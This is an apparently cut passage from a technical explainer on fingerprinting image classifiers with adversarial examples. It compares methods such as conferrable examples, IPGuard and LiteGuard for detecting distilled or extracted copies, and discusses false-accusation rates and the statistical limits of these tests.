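Nakkiran's non-transferring examples almost never drew the attacker's label from unfamiliar networks, but his attack did not have to fool any copies. The errors that copies most easily learn from a source's answers may therefore also be the ones that independent models tend to learn on their own. This is only a possibility, because Nakkiran also chose the wrong label in advance, while Lukas and his co-authors accepted whichever wrong label the search found.

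### Errors too close to the boundary to inherit

*IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019), an older method, identifies a model by the labels it gives to points near its decision boundary. It does not specifically select errors that copies share.

Lukas and colleagues reimplemented IPGuard and tested its points on copies trained from scratch. The copies gave the source's label on 17.61% of the points, and independent models did so on 16.29%. The copies missed more than four-fifths of the source's labels even though they had learned from its answers. A copy's boundary may run close to the source's, but a small shift is enough to put these points on the other side. Many of a source's adversarial errors evidently depend on details of its boundary that are too fine to survive copying.

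Conferrable examples detected copies better than IPGuard did. With 100 pictures each, conferrable examples reached an AUC of 1.0 and IPGuard reached 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen copy matches the source's labels more often than a randomly chosen independent model does, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A perfect AUC is possible even though independent models match 42% of the time, because the owner counts matches over many pictures. One match is weak evidence, since a copy is only about twice as likely as an independent model to produce it. Over 100 pictures, a typical copy would match about 85 times and a typical independent model about 42 times. Chance variation of around five matches is rarely enough to make up that difference.

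Both AUCs come from very few models, apparently ten copies and ten independent models. With so few, the AUC of a test that cannot tell copies from independent models has a standard error of about 0.13, so 0.63 is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The perfect result is also uncertain, because even if the owner had fixed the threshold beforehand, clearing all ten independent models would be compatible with a false accusation rate of up to 26%.

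### What preserved the shared errors

The errors also passed to copies with a different architecture from the source. On CIFAR-10, DenseNet and VGG copies of the ResNet20 still gave enough of its wrong labels for the owner to recognise them as copies. A second experiment used 100 classes from ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with very small pictures, and included independent models of each architecture. The source was again a ResNet20, and ε was 0.15.

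| Architecture | Copy | Independent model | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 97% | 47% | 50 points |
| ResNet56 | 99% | 50% | 49 points |
| DenseNet | 90% | 47% | 43 points |
| VGG19 | 76% | 34% | 42 points |
| MobileNetV2 | 97% | 61% | 36 points |

The VGG19 copy gave the source's labels much less often than the MobileNetV2 copy, but the independent VGG19 also gave them less often than any other independent model. The VGG19 copy's excess over its independent counterpart is slightly higher than MobileNetV2's. Juuti and colleagues' grid lacked the independent models needed for this comparison. The copy with the source's architecture had the largest excess, though only by a point over ResNet56. Training on the source's answers can evidently pass errors to a copy with a different architecture, at least among convolutional networks. The search here used models of several architectures,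 which probably favoured errors that transfer between architectures.

The shared errors also persisted when the query data changed. Copies trained on CINIC pictures were about two points less accurate than those trained on CIFAR-10, yet they gave the source's wrong labels more often. Independent models gave those labels less often when trained on CINIC. If the copies had acquired these errors from the photographs, using unfamiliar photographs should have made the errors less common. The result therefore suggests that the copies acquired them from the source's answers.

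In the ImageNet32 experiment, the Knockoff method made a copy using even less favourable queries, which were pictures from another domain. The copy labelled only 47.4% of test pictures correctly but reproduced 98% of the source's wrong labels.

### What reduced them

Lukas and colleagues trained copies on true labels for part of the training set and the source model's labels for the rest. As the share of true labels grew, the copies repeated fewer of the source's errors, though the owner could still recognise the copies when half the labels were true. Their accuracy stayed between 89.1% and 89.5%. This is good evidence that training on the source's labels causes the shared errors, because the share of those labels was what varied.

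Adversarial training had the largest effect. At ε = 0.025, copies trained this way gave the source's wrong label only 15% of the time, compared with more than 50% for ordinary independent models. They had become resistant to small changes in general, much as in robust distillation, so a copy trained on the source's answers need not be fragile if its training penalises fragility. Testing whether the remaining 15% includes any inherited errors would require an independent model trained adversarially. The adversarially trained copy's accuracy was 89.8%, compared with 89.2% for an ordinary copy, although adversarial training against larger changes usually reduces accuracy.

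Starting from a pretrained network also removed the fingerprint, but only when the thief had CIFAR-10 images. The network, pretrained on ImageNet32, exceeded 80% accuracy after one pass through the CIFAR-10 data. Lukas and colleagues suggest that it needed too few updates to pick up the source's errors. Its existing features may also have been good enough for the task, so that training did less to make it learn the source's features. Neither explanation fully accounts for the result with CINIC, where the fingerprint survived the same pretrained start. The pretrained network may have needed more training on CINIC, or the source's predictions may have differed more from the true labels there.

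### Copies made to fail differently

The shared errors that help an owner identify stolen copies are a problem for a seller who distributes one classifier to many buyers. One buyer can search for an adversarial example on their own copy and use it against the others. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, change the model for each buyer so that such examples do not carry over.

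These versions differ from the copies discussed so far because the seller edits the original instead of training a new network on its answers. In one method, the seller adds a small component's output to the classifier's output. This creates many steep bumps and holes in the class scores, in different places for each buyer. An attack that follows the slope of the scores ends in a nearby hole that another buyer's version doesn't have. Another method links each class to a random partner, so that part of a change aimed at one class affects the other instead.

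The test used GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, and an attack that uses only the model's top label. When the seller used the bumps and holes, adversarial examples found on one buyer's version fooled another buyer's version 0.5% of the time. The rate was 6.5% when the seller instead trained a separate model for each buyer from a different seed.

Models that contain the same classifier can therefore share fewer of the errors an attack finds than independently trained models do. But the added component may steer the attack away from the original errors without removing them, so an adversarial example made on the seller's unedited classifier might still fool every version. The protection also weakens gradually when several buyers pool their versions to search for an adversarial example.

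### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations include many more independent models. In *LiteGuard*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested five fingerprinting methods on a CIFAR-100 classifier, using 100 independent models with various architectures and seeds. The stolen set contained the source classifier and 15 models for each of six ways of disguising it. One of the six, distillation, trains a new network on the source's outputs, while the other five edit the source's weights.

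The table gives the AUC for fine-tuned versions of the source, distilled copies and the whole stolen set. UAP uses a single change that makes the source misclassify many pictures. ADV-TRA uses a series of altered pictures that passes through several class regions. MetaV and LiteGuard train their test pictures together with a small program that takes the suspect model's outputs as input.

| Method | Fine-tuned | Distilled | All |
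|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 0.990 | 0.581 | 0.708 |
| UAP | 0.903 | 0.703 | 0.752 |
| MetaV | 0.776 | 0.603 | 0.676 |
| ADV-TRA | 0.993 | 0.816 | 0.845 |
| LiteGuard | 0.996 | 0.786 | 0.936 |

IPGuard's results confirm the earlier finding on a larger scale. Its points almost perfectly identify models that kept the source's weights, but barely separate distilled copies from independent models. ADV-TRA does much better on distilled copies, so these copies share some larger features of the source's decision boundary even where they don't match its exact position. Some of that advantage could come from architecture, if the distilled copies were built more like the source than the independent models were. The comparison did not include conferrable examples, and it gave MetaV only one model of each kind to learn from, when MetaV normally uses many more.

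An AUC of 0.816 also falls well short of proving theft. If an owner compared one distilled copy with one independent model, the independent model would look more like a copy about 18% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues found that a source's ordinary mistakes identify copies better than IPGuard does. They also combined the two methods by starting IPGuard's search from pictures that the source already misclassified. This raised IPGuard's detection rate by 10 percentage points on one set of benchmarks, with false accusations still limited to 5%.

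### False accusations

Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, measured how such tests perform when an owner applies them with a threshold. They compared each of four source models, trained on flowers or dog breeds, with 36 models derived from the other three. This gave 144 comparisons in which the tested model was not derived from the source model. They also made eight copies by extraction.

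IPGuard flagged 30.6% of the innocent models and 50% of the extracted copies. If one suspect in ten were a copy, then among 1,000 suspects it would flag 50 copies and about 275 innocent models, so only 15% of the flagged models would be copies. MetaV did better, flagging 4.8% of innocent models and seven of the eight copies. SAC flagged every copy but also 39.6% of innocent models, although it had detected the most copies when Godinot and colleagues limited false positives to 5%. How reliable a method appears can depend largely on whether someone has calibrated it on suitable independent models.

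These errors are accidental, but an owner could also produce them on purpose. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) describes how a dishonest developer could register a fingerprint and later use it to accuse independent developers. If the fingerprint uses adversarial examples, the developer needs ones that lead as many unrelated models as possible to the same wrong label, the opposite of conferrable examples.

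Shao and colleagues show that similar tricks work on tests that compare models' outputs without requiring a mistake. They reversed the sign in FGSM to make pictures easier to classify, so that unrelated models all gave the right answer with high confidence. On dog breeds, this cut the average distance between the source and independent models from 0.131 to 0.093 under a test called ModelDiff. Models derived from the source had an average distance of 0.108, so the independent models were now closer to the source, on average, than the stolen copies were.

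Their remedy is to make the owner commit to a pattern in advance, such as a 256-bit logo. The owner alters a set of pictures until the source's outputs encode the pattern, and a suspect model must reproduce at least 68.4% of the bits. A model whose bits were random would pass about once in a billion attempts. Independent models trained on similar data need not behave randomly, but in the tests they matched only about half the bits. The two versions of the method flagged all eight extracted copies and none of the innocent models. Eight copies are too few to establish a detection rate, and the method's inventors ran the tests.

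Before accepting a fingerprint made of adversarial examples, a court or registry could test the registered images on independent models. It would have to use models the accuser had never seen, because images that don't fool the independent models used to make them can still fool new ones.
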